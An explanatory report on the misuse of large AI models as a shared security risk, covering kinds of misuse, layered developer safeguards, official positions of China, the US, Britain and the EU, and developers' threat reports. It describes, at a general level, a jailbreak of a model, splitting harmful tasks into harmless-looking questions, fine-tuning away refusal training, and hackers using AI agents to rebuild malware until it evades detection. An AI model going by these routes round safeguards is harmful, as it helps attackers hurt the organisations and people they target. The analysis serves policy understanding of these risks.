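# Misuse of large AI models as a security risk shared by all countries, and the effect of competition on safeguards

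## What misuse of a large AI model means, and what safeguards do

People misuse a large AI model when they deliberately use it to cause harm. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, describes hackers with apparent ties to Russian state espionage who had Claude rebuild their malware until security products could no longer detect it. The hackers targeted more than 20 organisations, including ministries, embassies and drone makers. Most of the organisations were in Ukraine or elsewhere in Europe.

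A large model is an AI system that is trained on very large amounts of data and can do many different tasks, from writing prose to programming. The models behind Claude, ChatGPT and the Chinese service Kimi are examples. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from experts in more than 30 countries, calls such systems general-purpose AI. A frontier developer is a company that builds models at or near the highest current level of ability. A model works as an agent when it does more than answer questions and carries out many steps by itself with software tools. In the Russian operation, agents registered web addresses, sent phishing emails and watched for victims who fell for them.

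Definitions of misuse vary. *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025), a study from a Stockholm peace research institute, defines misuse as any intentional use that a technology's creators did not plan and would object to. This definition works for a criminal who tricks a chatbot, but it works badly for a security service that commissions its own model to track dissidents, because the creator intended that use. A definition based on deliberate harm covers both cases, but outsiders often cannot tell what a user intended.

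Misuse does not include accidents. If a model makes up a fact in a medical answer and a patient is harmed, nobody intended the harm, and Bengio and colleagues class this as a malfunction. They also count loss of control, meaning scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, as a malfunction. An agent that breaks into a company on a criminal's orders is a case of misuse, however many steps it takes alone, because a person chose the goal.

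The last basic term, uplift, means how much more harm someone can do with a model than with the other means available. Anthropic looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. The amount of uplift depends on which other means the model is compared with. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak for Anthropic's model Fable 5 and used it to find software flaws. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company's tests then showed that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. The jailbreak therefore gave its user some uplift over a person with no AI, but almost none over a person with any of those weaker models.

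### The kinds of misuse

Governments and developers treat six kinds of misuse as security threats, some because of how often they happen and others because of how much harm a single case could do.

Cyber intrusion has the widest range of perpetrators, from state espionage services to non-state actors, meaning criminals, terrorist groups, companies and individuals who do not act for a government. They use models to find weaknesses in software, write malicious code, run commands inside the victim's network and sort the stolen data. The operations Anthropic stopped relied on stolen passwords, unpatched devices and phishing. Anthropic saw no entirely new technique in them, but they moved at a pace that used to take a team. The fear is therefore mainly that attacks will become more frequent, though a few attacks on critical infrastructure could do severe harm. Bengio and colleagues are more cautious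 about whether AI has raised the total number of attacks, because better detection would also raise the number recorded.

People worry about AI models helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons because one success could be catastrophic, even though known cases are few. Much of the concern is that a model might guide novices through laboratory work that otherwise takes long training. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule this out. For state weapons programmes, the concern is that a model would save experts time. The five biological cases Anthropic published in September 2026 all involved working scientists, some with links to state or military institutes, who used Claude for tasks such as planning experiments, analysing data and drafting grant applications.

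In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, David Stiefel takes the September report as clear evidence that some people will try to misuse AI. Anthropic's wording on the biology cases is weaker, since it does not assert that the scientists intended harm. Much of the work could equally serve vaccines or medicines. The cases do show that researchers in sensitive fields will evade a developer's controls to use its models.

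Influence operations are covert attempts to shift what people believe. Governments, state media, party operatives and advertising firms for hire all run them. A model lets them produce more text, translate it, attribute it to invented authors and remove traces of who is behind it. The fear is that models will make these operations more frequent, though most of the material Anthropic has found so far drew little or no real audience. One reason, according to Bengio and colleagues, is that getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it. A single well-timed fake could still matter in a close election. Boulanin and colleagues point to a false audio clip that spread days before Slovakia's 2023 vote, though whether it decided the result is disputed.

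State agencies, their contractors and commercial spyware firms use models to build surveillance software and to read posts in bulk. One Chinese unit that gathers intelligence on religious affairs used to need many teams of analysts; with an AI assistant, a single office now produces thousands of investigations a month. A small staff can therefore watch far more people, and those it picks out may face arrest. Surveillance does not fit easily into the idea of a danger common to all countries, because a government that watches its own dissidents is unlikely to call that misuse.

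The harm from fraud depends almost entirely on how often it happens. Criminals and unscrupulous companies use models to hold conversations with thousands of targets at once and to fake voices and faces. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker 80% of the time. Nobody has good figures for the total damage, partly because embarrassed victims do not report the fraud.

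Work on conventional weapons is the newest category in Anthropic's reporting. The users were engineers and defence researchers in China and Russia and a weapons cell in northern Yemen. They already had hardware and expertise, and used Claude mostly for software engineering, such as writing rocket guidance code or the control system of a drone swarm. The number of users is small, and the concern is what their weapons could do. An arms engineer may not be breaking any law at home, so "misuse" in this category means breaking the developer's rules and endangering the people the weapon would be used against.

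### The layers of safeguards

A safeguard is any measure a developer uses to prevent, detect or stop misuse. Each one sometimes fails, so developers combine several, an approach they call defence in depth.

The innermost layer of safeguards is training the model to refuse harmful requests. People rate the model's answers, and further training makes it more likely to give the kind they rated well. Developers also write jailbreaks and train the model to resist them. Some remove dangerous material from the data before training begins. These methods take staff time and computing before release, but very little per conversation afterwards. Removing data takes more resources because the datasets are huge, and sorting errors also discard useful knowledge. Refusal training is weak against attacks the developer did not foresee, and a user can often split a harmful task into questions that each look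 harmless.

Filters, usually called classifiers, are smaller AI systems that check the user's request and the model's answer and block the exchange if it looks dangerous. They run separately from the model, and Anthropic tells its business customers to treat a filter's block and the model's own refusal as separate events. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) give unusually precise figures for extra computing and refusals, though they all work at Anthropic and their filters cover only CBRN topics. An earlier version increased computing by 23% and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic, about one exchange in 260. The newer one flags 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

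It also needs far less computing, because it works in two steps. A very light check screens every exchange, reusing calculations the model has already made while answering. Only suspicious exchanges go on to a heavier check. The two-step system needs one fortieth of the computing of a one-step filter that the same team built, which needed about 50% more than the previous generation. If the 23% figure carries over, the new filters add a little under 1% to the computing the model needs.

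False alarms can therefore be a bigger drawback of filters than the computing they need. A filter that covers a wide subject, or that must not miss anything, blocks many innocent people. Anthropic gave Fable 5's filters a large "safety margin", meaning that they deliberately block requests that are probably harmless. In the month before launch, the company also doubled the number of people working on the problem by moving staff from other teams. It blocked almost everything in biology at first because, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), perfecting the filters before launch would have delayed general release by weeks or months. An update in August reduced by about 85% the number of biology requests that the system handed to a weaker model. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so professional biologists still could not use the model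 for drug research. Developers can to some extent choose between releasing a product late and releasing one that turns customers away.

Account monitoring looks for patterns after the fact. Anthropic used automated checks and human investigators to identify 832 accounts that it banned for breaking its cyber rules between March 2025 and March 2026. Monitoring can catch misuse that filters miss. For example, one buyer for Russian defence customers sent Claude price requests and tender documents that were mundane individually and suspicious only when put together. Monitoring takes investigators' time and reduces customers' privacy, because a developer can review only the conversations it has kept. Fable 5 users had to accept that Anthropic would store their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports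 that some independent evaluators withheld their confidential test questions for this reason, and that filters kept others from completing their tests. A ban also may not keep a user out for long. In one of the biology cases, the operator of a banned reseller platform was back within days.

Identity checks for risky uses help where filters cannot, because a vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory may ask the same question. Anthropic built its biology filter to keep novices away from known weapons, so the filter let two projects on venoms and toxins proceed largely unimpeded. The company concluded that only trusted-user programmes can safely offer the most advanced biological abilities, and it now runs one for life scientists. It also uses signs that an account is trustworthy to reduce false alarms. Honest users face paperwork and waiting, and those without a recognised employer may find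 it hard to qualify. To avoid the checks, dishonest users turn to resellers with false names and stolen credit cards.

A lack of identity checks can also lead to legitimate users losing access. On 12 June 2026, after learning of the Amazon jailbreak, the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to verify nationality immediately, so it shut both models off for everyone. General access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

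Restricting who can use a model is the strictest layer of safeguards. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. The developer gives up sales to everyone else, and defenders outside the group cannot use the model.

### Closed and open-weight models

Most of these layers depend on the developer controlling access to the model. A closed model runs only on the computers of the developer or its partners, who can monitor its use and cut it off. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter the weights, the numbers set in training that determine the model's answers. This openness lets researchers examine the model, people with little money adapt it to their own language or trade, and users keep sensitive data on their own machines.

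Releasing the weights also removes most of the protection. Monitoring, bans and identity checks depend on a server that the downloader does not use, and filters are separate programs that the downloader can leave out. A company that hosts an open-weight model for customers can still apply all of these safeguards, but a malicious user can run the model without that company. No one can undo the release. Sites such as Hugging Face can delete their copies, which deters casual users but does not affect copies that people have already saved.

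Refusal training stays in a model's weights when they are copied, but a determined user can undo it by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further, in this case on examples of compliance. Removing dangerous material from the training data is harder to undo, because the model never learned what the user wants from it. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this prevented harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences that developers add after training. A skilled user can still supply the missing material. Removal probably also suits some threats better than others, because a general assistant can do without much of virology, but a model that had never learned how programs fail would be bad at programming.

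Closed models can also end up outside their developers' control. Thieves could steal the weights, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025. Competitors can also make a partial copy by distillation, which means training another model on the original's outputs to reproduce its abilities. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the issue because the copiers are its rivals, warns that its safeguards do not carry over to such copies. This is true at least of filters and account checks, which sit outside the model and so cannot be copied from its answers.

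### Three claims to test

The case for treating misuse as a common danger, and for worrying about competition, rests on the claims that misuse is growing, that all countries share the risk, and that competition weakens safeguards. Each claim needs its own evidence.

A rise in reported cases alone does not prove that misuse is growing, because developers now look harder for misuse and publish more about it. Better evidence would compare the harm people did with a model to the harm they could have done without one, but that is much harder to measure.

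A risk can be shared simply because every country has its own hackers and fraudsters. It can also be shared as a weakest-link problem, in which everyone's protection depends on the least protected member. The reseller platform in Anthropic's biology cases used more permissive models to answer prompts that Claude would refuse, so one company's strict safeguards gave people limited protection while other companies' safeguards were weaker. Boulanin and colleagues call managing AI risk a collective action problem and want governments to set minimum standards together.

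The claim about competition starts from an externality, a harm that falls on people other than those whose decision causes it. Safeguards take up developers' staff, cause delays and annoy customers, while Bengio and colleagues note that developers bear only some of the potential harm from the risks. A company with rivals close behind would then have reason to spend too little on safeguards. But suspected weaknesses can also hurt a developer, as when a suspected gap in Fable 5's safeguards took Anthropic's newest product off the market for nearly three weeks.

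## How governments and expert bodies describe the risk

In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, an early agreement that misuse of the most advanced AI models is a common danger. The signatories were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they also mentioned disinformation. They agreed to work together because many risks from AI are international by nature. They did not name any country or group as a likely misuser, which made it easier for rivals to sign. Later official texts differ most in whether they name likely misusers.

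### What officials count as misuse

Chinese diplomats describe the risk in general terms. A typical example is *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development* (2026), which Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, delivered in August 2026. He mentioned reports that some models can attack critical infrastructure, but named no model or attacker, and he called on countries to work together to prevent abuse and malicious use. Security was only one of his four themes; he also urged countries to encourage open source, warned against letting a few countries or companies monopolise AI, and backed the United Nations as the main place for making rules. Xi Jinping had set out the same position a month earlier in a speech that People's Daily (2026) printed, asking that AI serve both common prosperity and common security.

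Chinese technical guidance is more specific. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which Chinese standards bodies issued in September 2025, warns that extremists and terrorists could use AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. China's internet regulator released a newer version in September 2026. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that the newer version concentrates on agents and on AI in physical machines, and treats loss of control as a core risk. The framework is not legally binding, but public AI services must already pass a government security review before launch.

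Other Chinese documents cover fewer of these risks. The central government's November 2025 white paper on arms control linked AI to the misuse of chemicals but not to biological, nuclear or cyber threats. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, suggests that the government may simply have wanted to highlight a workshop it had held with the chemical weapons watchdog. Chinese agencies had raised the biological and nuclear risks elsewhere.

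Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, whose ministry runs China's intelligence services and secret police, was much blunter. His September 2026 article in the internet regulator's journal listed six risks. The first was that "hostile forces and individuals with ulterior motives" use AI to fabricate political rumours and stir up conflict, which he called a direct threat to China's political, institutional and ideological security. The second was cyberattacks. He named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability, but did not allege that anyone had used either against China. The other four risks were espionage and data leaks, American technology controls and alleged monopolies, the use of algorithms to make decisions in running society, and AI's effect on military operations.

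Some items on Chen's list are not misuse. An export control, for example, keeps technology away from people. Chen included it because he sees AI as a contest. His article opens by calling AI a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers (Cowhig's translation, *2026*, 2026). He also warned that leading countries may use national security as cover for technology controls and closed systems, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (*ШІ загрожує безпеці Китаю*, 2026). Beijing meanwhile rejected American calls to slow AI development (Rao, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, 2026).

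American officials describe misuse mainly as a threat to the United States. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 covers cyberattacks and CBRN weapons, and expects foreign adversaries to soon have the dangerous capabilities found in American models. Two months later Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected central control of AI by international bodies. President Trump has nevertheless supported using AI to verify that countries comply with the Biological Weapons Convention.

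In June 2026 the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, issued a rare joint public warning. Their five agencies expected advanced models to increase the cyber risk to businesses and governments within months, according to *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The statement describes the risk as one shared among allies rather than by all countries.

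The European Union addresses the risk by regulating companies, without identifying an enemy. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out four risks for developers of the most capable models to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. EU law classes such risks as systemic because harm can spread at scale through the many products that depend on one model.

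In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, both limited to non-military matters. This limit excludes armed forces, which are among the actors states fear most. The leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China, India and Brazil, issued a statement on AI in July 2025. It called for rules to reduce the risks but gave more space to development, sovereignty and the Global South's access to the technology.

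### What expert assessments add

The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest thing to a common expert view. According to Liu and Yuan's *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (2026), more than 100 experts compiled it. In the report, Bengio and colleagues divide malicious use into crime using AI-generated content, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. They have no separate heading for a government's surveillance of its own citizens.

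The strength of their evidence varies. They regard AI scams and fake sexual images as well documented, but found no systematic data on how common these are. They judged that manipulation with AI was not widespread in the real world, although in experiments AI-written text changed people's beliefs about as well as text written by humans. They were more certain about cyberattacks, in which criminal groups and attackers with state ties already use AI. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the flaws in real software, but they could not tell whether attackers or defenders would gain more from such abilities. They also found it hard to judge how much the need for materials and equipment still limits people trying to make biological and chemical weapons.

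Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, observes that the report describes possible paths to harm more than actual cases involving non-state actors. The remark appears in Lu, Xiao and colleagues' *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (2026), a collection of essays on misuse by such actors. The report came out in February 2026, before the two models that Chen named.

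Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the spy agency GCHQ, attaches probabilities to its forecasts. *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), its assessment of the threat up to 2028, draws on classified intelligence as well as industry, academic and public sources. British intelligence analysts express probabilities on a fixed scale of words, in which "unlikely" means 25 to 35%, "likely" 55 to 75%, "highly likely" 80 to 90%, and "almost certain" 95% or more.

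In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged it highly likely that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on the country's critical infrastructure by 2028. Ransomware locks a victim's files or systems until the victim pays. The NCSC also thought it highly likely that China, Russia and other states would routinely use AI in cyber operations by 2028 (Constantin 2026, *NCSC annual review*).

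One minor attack on a single water company, with malware that relied on AI, could make the ransomware forecast come true. The forecast therefore provides very little information about how much damage such attacks would do, although it does indicate how soon the NCSC expects them. It also doesn't imply a large number of attacks. If they come independently and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−m), where m is the average number expected over the period. A probability of 80 to 90% then corresponds to an m of only about 1.6 to 2.3.

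In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC says attackers' goals are unlikely to change fundamentally, but their speed, scale and efficiency are highly likely to increase. A year earlier, it was almost certain that AI would make parts of an intrusion more effective, though it thought fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027. Richard Horne, who runs the centre, blames weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for too long. In a speech covered in The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026), he warned of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents within months.

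The NCSC's counts do not show that rise yet. In the year to August 2026 it received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks, gave support in 337 cases and rated 80 as nationally significant, down from 204 in its previous annual review. These counts depend on what victims report and how officials grade it, so the drop does not prove that the danger fell. Most successful attackers still used known flaws, stolen passwords and trickery. Martin found much the same internationally, with reports of software flaws reaching record levels since June 2026 but no matching rise in attacks.

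Official statements are good evidence of what a government fears, whom it blames and what it wants others to do, but not of how large the risk is, because neither Chen's article nor the NCSC's incident counts show how much AI helped attackers.

### Why officials call the risk shared

People can access large models from almost anywhere. Sun Chenghao, another scholar at Tsinghua, writes that when terrorists use them for propaganda, the model's supplier, the server, the user and the intended audience are often in different countries. Police can act only in their own country. Lu Chuanying, who wrote the opening essay of the Tsinghua collection, adds that groups can base themselves where enforcement is weak. Open-weight models make the problem worse, because a model released in one country is in practice available in all of them.

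This is a sound argument for cooperation between police forces and regulators, but it is somewhat at odds with Chinese policy, which promotes open-source AI abroad while asking everyone to prevent malicious use. Xiao Qian proposes a compromise in which developers would openly release models with general reasoning and programming abilities but restrict those with proven CBRN or advanced deception abilities. Because hackers need programming ability, the compromise would protect more against CBRN weapons than against cyberattacks.

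Countries also run much of the same software. Chen and Horne describe the threat to it in nearly the same way: AI quickly finds many weaknesses, which attackers then exploit. Repairing a weakness in a widely used operating system protects people everywhere. But a government that discovers one may prefer to keep it secret for its own spies, so countries exposed to the same weakness may not all want it repaired.

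In early September 2026, Calif, a small security company in California, published a simulated attack on WeChat, the app on which much of daily life in China depends. Calif's researchers had used AI to build a worm, a malicious program that copies itself from one victim to the next. They said the worm could easily have compromised millions of accounts if released, according to Gulf News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026). Tencent, which owns WeChat, has since reduced the risk, as Thorbecke (2026) reports in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*.

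A real attack of this kind would have hurt China far more than any other country. But the ability to build the worm threatens everyone, because someone could use the same ability to attack the software another country depends on.

The demonstration may also have changed minds in Beijing. Chinese policymakers had until then paid more attention to immediate problems such as deepfakes and child safety. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, said in an AFP article carried by Gulf News that "warning shots" and jumps in ability had pushed AI up the government's list of priorities. Chen's article appeared within two weeks of Calif's, which fits this explanation, but Chen's alarm at Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber could explain the change just as well.

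The case for a common danger is much stronger for biological weapons. An attacker who releases a contagious pathogen cannot keep it inside one country, and it may reach the attacker's own. Even hostile governments therefore benefit when a developer in another country stops a terrorist from making such a weapon. Chemical weapons, toxins and radiological material do not create the same shared interest, because they mostly harm people near the place of release. Xiao Qian reports a broad international consensus that CBRN misuse is improbable, though its consequences would be extremely severe.

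A common interest has not produced strong rules even on biological weapons. In an essay summarised by AI Safety in China, Xiao Xi, a dean at Jilin University, notes that the Biological Weapons Convention still has no legally binding system for checking compliance. Xiao Xi blames great-power rivalry for weakening trust, and gives the example of developing countries that struggle to access biological databases they need for safety.

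Terrorists and criminals could use AI to attack any state, and Chinese scholars rely heavily on this argument. Xiao Qian concludes that no country can deal with such misuse alone, and that cooperating on it might build trust between rivals. Western scientists have endorsed a similar view. At a meeting in London in April 2026, researchers including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao warned that non-state actors with limited skills could acquire some of the hacking methods of states within a year. Tsinghua AIR, an AI institute at Tsinghua University, reports their statement in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

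Horne said in a June 2026 lecture that hostile governments were behind 75% of the past year's cyberattacks on British infrastructure (covered in RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*). An agreement that dealt only with criminals and terrorists would not cover most of those attacks.

Governments would also have to agree on who counts as a dangerous non-state actor. Li Qiang, writing in the Tsinghua collection, defines the term broadly enough to include companies, universities and charities, and lists attempts to split the country among the threats. The British government would probably see some of the people involved in such attempts as campaigners. A group that one government wants to stop may also be useful to another. Li notes that many non-state groups joined the cyber operations on both sides of the war in Ukraine.

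### Reasons to doubt the description

States also misuse AI themselves, and they rarely mention it. Chen did not discuss China's own hacking, which Beijing routinely denies. Earlier in 2026, leaked documents appeared to show a Chinese state-backed platform for rehearsing attacks on neighbouring countries' critical infrastructure. The Financial Times reported in June that Anthropic had placed engineers inside the US National Security Agency to help it use Mythos for offensive cyber operations. Guo and Li (2026) describe this report in *UK agency alleges China AI cyberattack threat* and note that it remained unclear whether the engineers were helping with active operations.

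These cases are strong evidence against calling the risk "shared" in the sense that all governments want the same limits on AI. Each government has reasons to restrict its rivals' use of AI but not its own. Their interests still overlap in part, because a state that hacks with AI can also want to stop a criminal gang from doing so.

Exposure and defences are also unequal across countries. In one year, the NCSC's early-warning service alerted 8,500 British organisations to signs of a suspected break-in. Many poorer countries would struggle to match that service. Most of the world's defenders also lack access to Mythos 5. A report for China's World Internet Conference, written with help from about 40 Chinese and international experts, criticises how few countries take part in cross-border safety tests of frontier models.

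Rich countries are not always safer, because they have more to lose when their computers stop working. Malicious cyber activity costs British organisations an estimated £14.7 billion a year, according to government research, and Jaguar Land Rover reported direct costs of about £196 million from one attack in 2025. Attackers can also use a poor country with weak defences as a base for harming a rich one. Inequality between countries therefore affects who should pay for protection more than whether countries should cooperate.

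China's concern with political and ideological security is a more serious obstacle. Chen's phrase "individuals with ulterior motives" could mean foreign agents, but it could also cover Chinese citizens who criticise the government. Chinese police already treat rumours as a form of AI misuse. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree, reports that in June 2026 police in Shanxi province publicised five cases of people who had used AI to create and spread rumours. Democracies also worry about political fakes, especially before elections. But much of what Chinese officials call a harmful rumour would be lawful speech in those countries, and their governments could hardly help to suppress it.

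The difference affects how each side tests its models. A Chinese government think tank quoted in AI Safety in China found that foreign evaluations tend to focus on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. Two governments could therefore both promise to test models for misuse but test for different things. They could agree more easily about cyberattacks and weapons than about political speech.

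### Britain's accusation and Beijing's reply

On 3 November 2026 the NCSC published its annual review, and Horne said China "highly likely has the intent" to use AI against Britain's critical infrastructure and was the country best placed to do so. He called China's activity the most sophisticated and sustained cyber challenge Britain faces.

The first reply came the same evening in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Xiao Xinguang, chief software architect at the Chinese security company Antiy, said Western countries had done most to turn advanced AI into a weapon. In his view, they wanted to keep their ability to attack while denying their targets the means to deter them.

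Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, responded officially the next day. According to Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026), Mao accused Britain of politicising cybersecurity to suppress China's AI development. Mao then called AI-related cyber risk a common challenge for all countries and asked for new rules under the United Nations.

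Mao's point about a common challenge did not answer the accusation, because AI-assisted hacking could threaten every country even if China were Britain's most capable attacker. It shifted the discussion from who attacks Britain to who should write the rules, and towards a forum that Beijing prefers.

Horne also wanted the British statement to persuade companies to replace neglected technology, and naming an adversary makes that demand more urgent. Part of the evidence behind the NCSC's assessments is classified, so outsiders cannot fully check its judgement about Chinese intentions. One of the review's public case studies covers a December 2025 attack on Poland's energy grid that could have cut off power to 500,000 people. Britain and the EU blamed Russia's FSB for the attack, so the case shows that states do attack power grids but is not evidence about China's plans.

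Chinese scholars see a wider pattern in such accusations. Sun Chenghao told AFP that both powers were developing a more realistic and shared understanding of the risks, but that China feared "security" could become a tool to restrict its technology. Xiao Qian similarly objects to Britain renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, arguing that cooperation becomes harder once national security dominates the discussion. A British official could reasonably answer that suspicions of Chinese government hacking also make it hard to cooperate with China on hacking.

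There is some evidence that Beijing's concern is sincere. Chen gave cyberattacks a prominent place among his six risks even though he was writing in a Chinese regulator's own journal, where he had less need to reassure foreign governments. He and Horne agree that AI makes existing weaknesses much easier to find and exploit. Both governments therefore have a reason to exchange warnings about criminals' tools and newly found flaws, even though neither is likely to believe what the other says about its own hacking.

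## Recorded cases of misuse

The most detailed public evidence of how people misuse large models comes from the companies that sell them. These companies can read what a hacker or propagandist asked a model to do, which police and victims rarely can. But each company sees only how its own models are used, chooses which cases to publish, and usually loses track of an operation once the user takes the results elsewhere.

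### How developers find misuse

Automated checks first flag suspicious activity. Classifiers scan requests and answers, and other software checks account data, such as whether a login came through a network that resellers use. Investigators then examine the flagged activity and search for other accounts that share the same servers, login routes or standing instructions. Some cases start with a tip instead. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after researchers from the All Eyes on Wagner project alerted it, and a fake grassroots campaign in Kenya after OpenAI passed on a warning about repeat offenders on ChatGPT.

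Investigators work out who is behind an account from technical traces, public records and what users reveal about themselves. Staff of Iranian propaganda institutions hid their location with VPNs and registered with foreign phone numbers, but repeatedly told Claude where they worked and what their jobs were. Other attributions are weaker. Anthropic had high confidence in linking one influence campaign to officials of the United Arab Emirates, but only low confidence that an attempt to recruit informants against Uyghur fighters in Syria was made by a contractor rather than by Chinese state security itself. Outsiders cannot properly check these judgements because the conversations are private.

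The company then bans every account it can connect to the user, adds the user's habits to its automated checks and often passes information to authorities and other companies. In threat reports, "disrupted" mostly refers to these steps. The people involved usually remain free and keep whatever the model has already made for them.

Some misuse never enters these records. The developer does not see what a person does with an open-weight model on a private computer. Under some business agreements, the developer stores no conversations, and the reseller platform in Anthropic's biology cases used such a service to hide what its customers asked. Hackers who steal a company's access keys appear in the logs as that company. The published record is narrower still. Anthropic chose the cases in its September 2026 report because they were notable and new, and warns that they are not typical, so an average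 over them would mean very little.

### The study of 832 banned accounts

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), who all work for Anthropic, looked for patterns in a larger group of 832 accounts in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*. These were only some of the accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking in the year to March 2026, because the researchers included an account only if they knew enough about the user's actions to match them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking methods. Users whom Anthropic stopped after one or two requests probably left too little detail to be included, so the sample is likely to lean towards busier hackers.

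Most of these people used Claude to prepare attacks. About 69% used it to help develop tools, chiefly malware, and 65% wanted to make files or code harder to detect. Only 54 of the 832, or 6.5%, used it to move between computers inside a victim's network. Those 54 had the highest average risk score of any group the researchers examined, 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample.

Guru and colleagues devised the score themselves. It adds three parts: how threatening the user appears, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible impact. Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply their parts, so a zero in any part makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues added the parts so that someone who had built working malware but had no known victim would still score high, because such a person is worth catching early. A high score therefore does not mean that anyone was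 harmed, and they state that their scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may have contributed. There were about 0.50 higher-risk accounts for every low-risk one in the first half (33.5 ÷ 66.5) and about 1.28 in the second (56.1 ÷ 43.9). If the hackers had not changed and better detection explained the whole rise, Anthropic's chance of catching and documenting a higher-risk user, relative to a low-risk one, would have had to become roughly 2.5 times as high. That is a large increase for one year, but not impossible for a young team that was learning what serious misuse looks like.

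Part of the rise could also come from how the score is calculated. It draws on Anthropic's own classifiers and threat intelligence, so if those improved during the year, the same behaviour could have scored higher. The share of accounts above a cut-off can also jump when many accounts are just below it and their scores rise slightly.

Some evidence of a real change does not depend on the score. Attempts to list the accounts on a victim's system became 8.9% more common and automated data theft 6.2% more common, while tool development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. This suggests users were moving from preparing attacks to carrying them out. Fuller case notes probably do not explain these changes, because the typical account used 16 techniques in both halves. But the changes are much smaller than the jump in risk levels, and they come from the same selected accounts. Hackers probably started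 using Claude for more dangerous work, but the factor of 1.7 is too uncertain to use as a growth rate. The study also presents the number of hackers using AI as growing, but a change in percentages cannot show this.

Technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the score. The correlation was 0.28, so differences in skill account for about 8% of the variation (0.28 squared). Beginners could therefore rank among the more worrying users, although the same team judged both skill and risk.

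One user, the group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic made public in November 2025 and labels GTG-1002, had the maximum score of 100. Anthropic suspects that a state sponsored it. The group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries using 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users each used. Unlike them, it had set up Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to search for targets, break in, move through networks and take data largely by itself. By September 2026 Anthropic had seen criminals and a lone activist work the same way, in part because free software that anyone can download now does much of the setup.

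### One espionage operation in many countries

The Russian operation that kept rebuilding its malware crossed borders at almost every step. Anthropic calls it GTG-20006. At least one of its operators speaks Russian, and its methods and targets fit Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hackers used an American company's model. They reached their victims through disposable rented servers, cloud email accounts, WhatsApp and at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels. Guests who connected to the Wi-Fi could get malware on their phones or laptops. The hackers were particularly interested in Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers.

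Ukraine was the main target. The hackers probed email and remote access systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations, copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components, and stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system. They also took mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office. Other victims had little to do with the war. One was a government technology authority in North Africa, where the hackers stole more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies.

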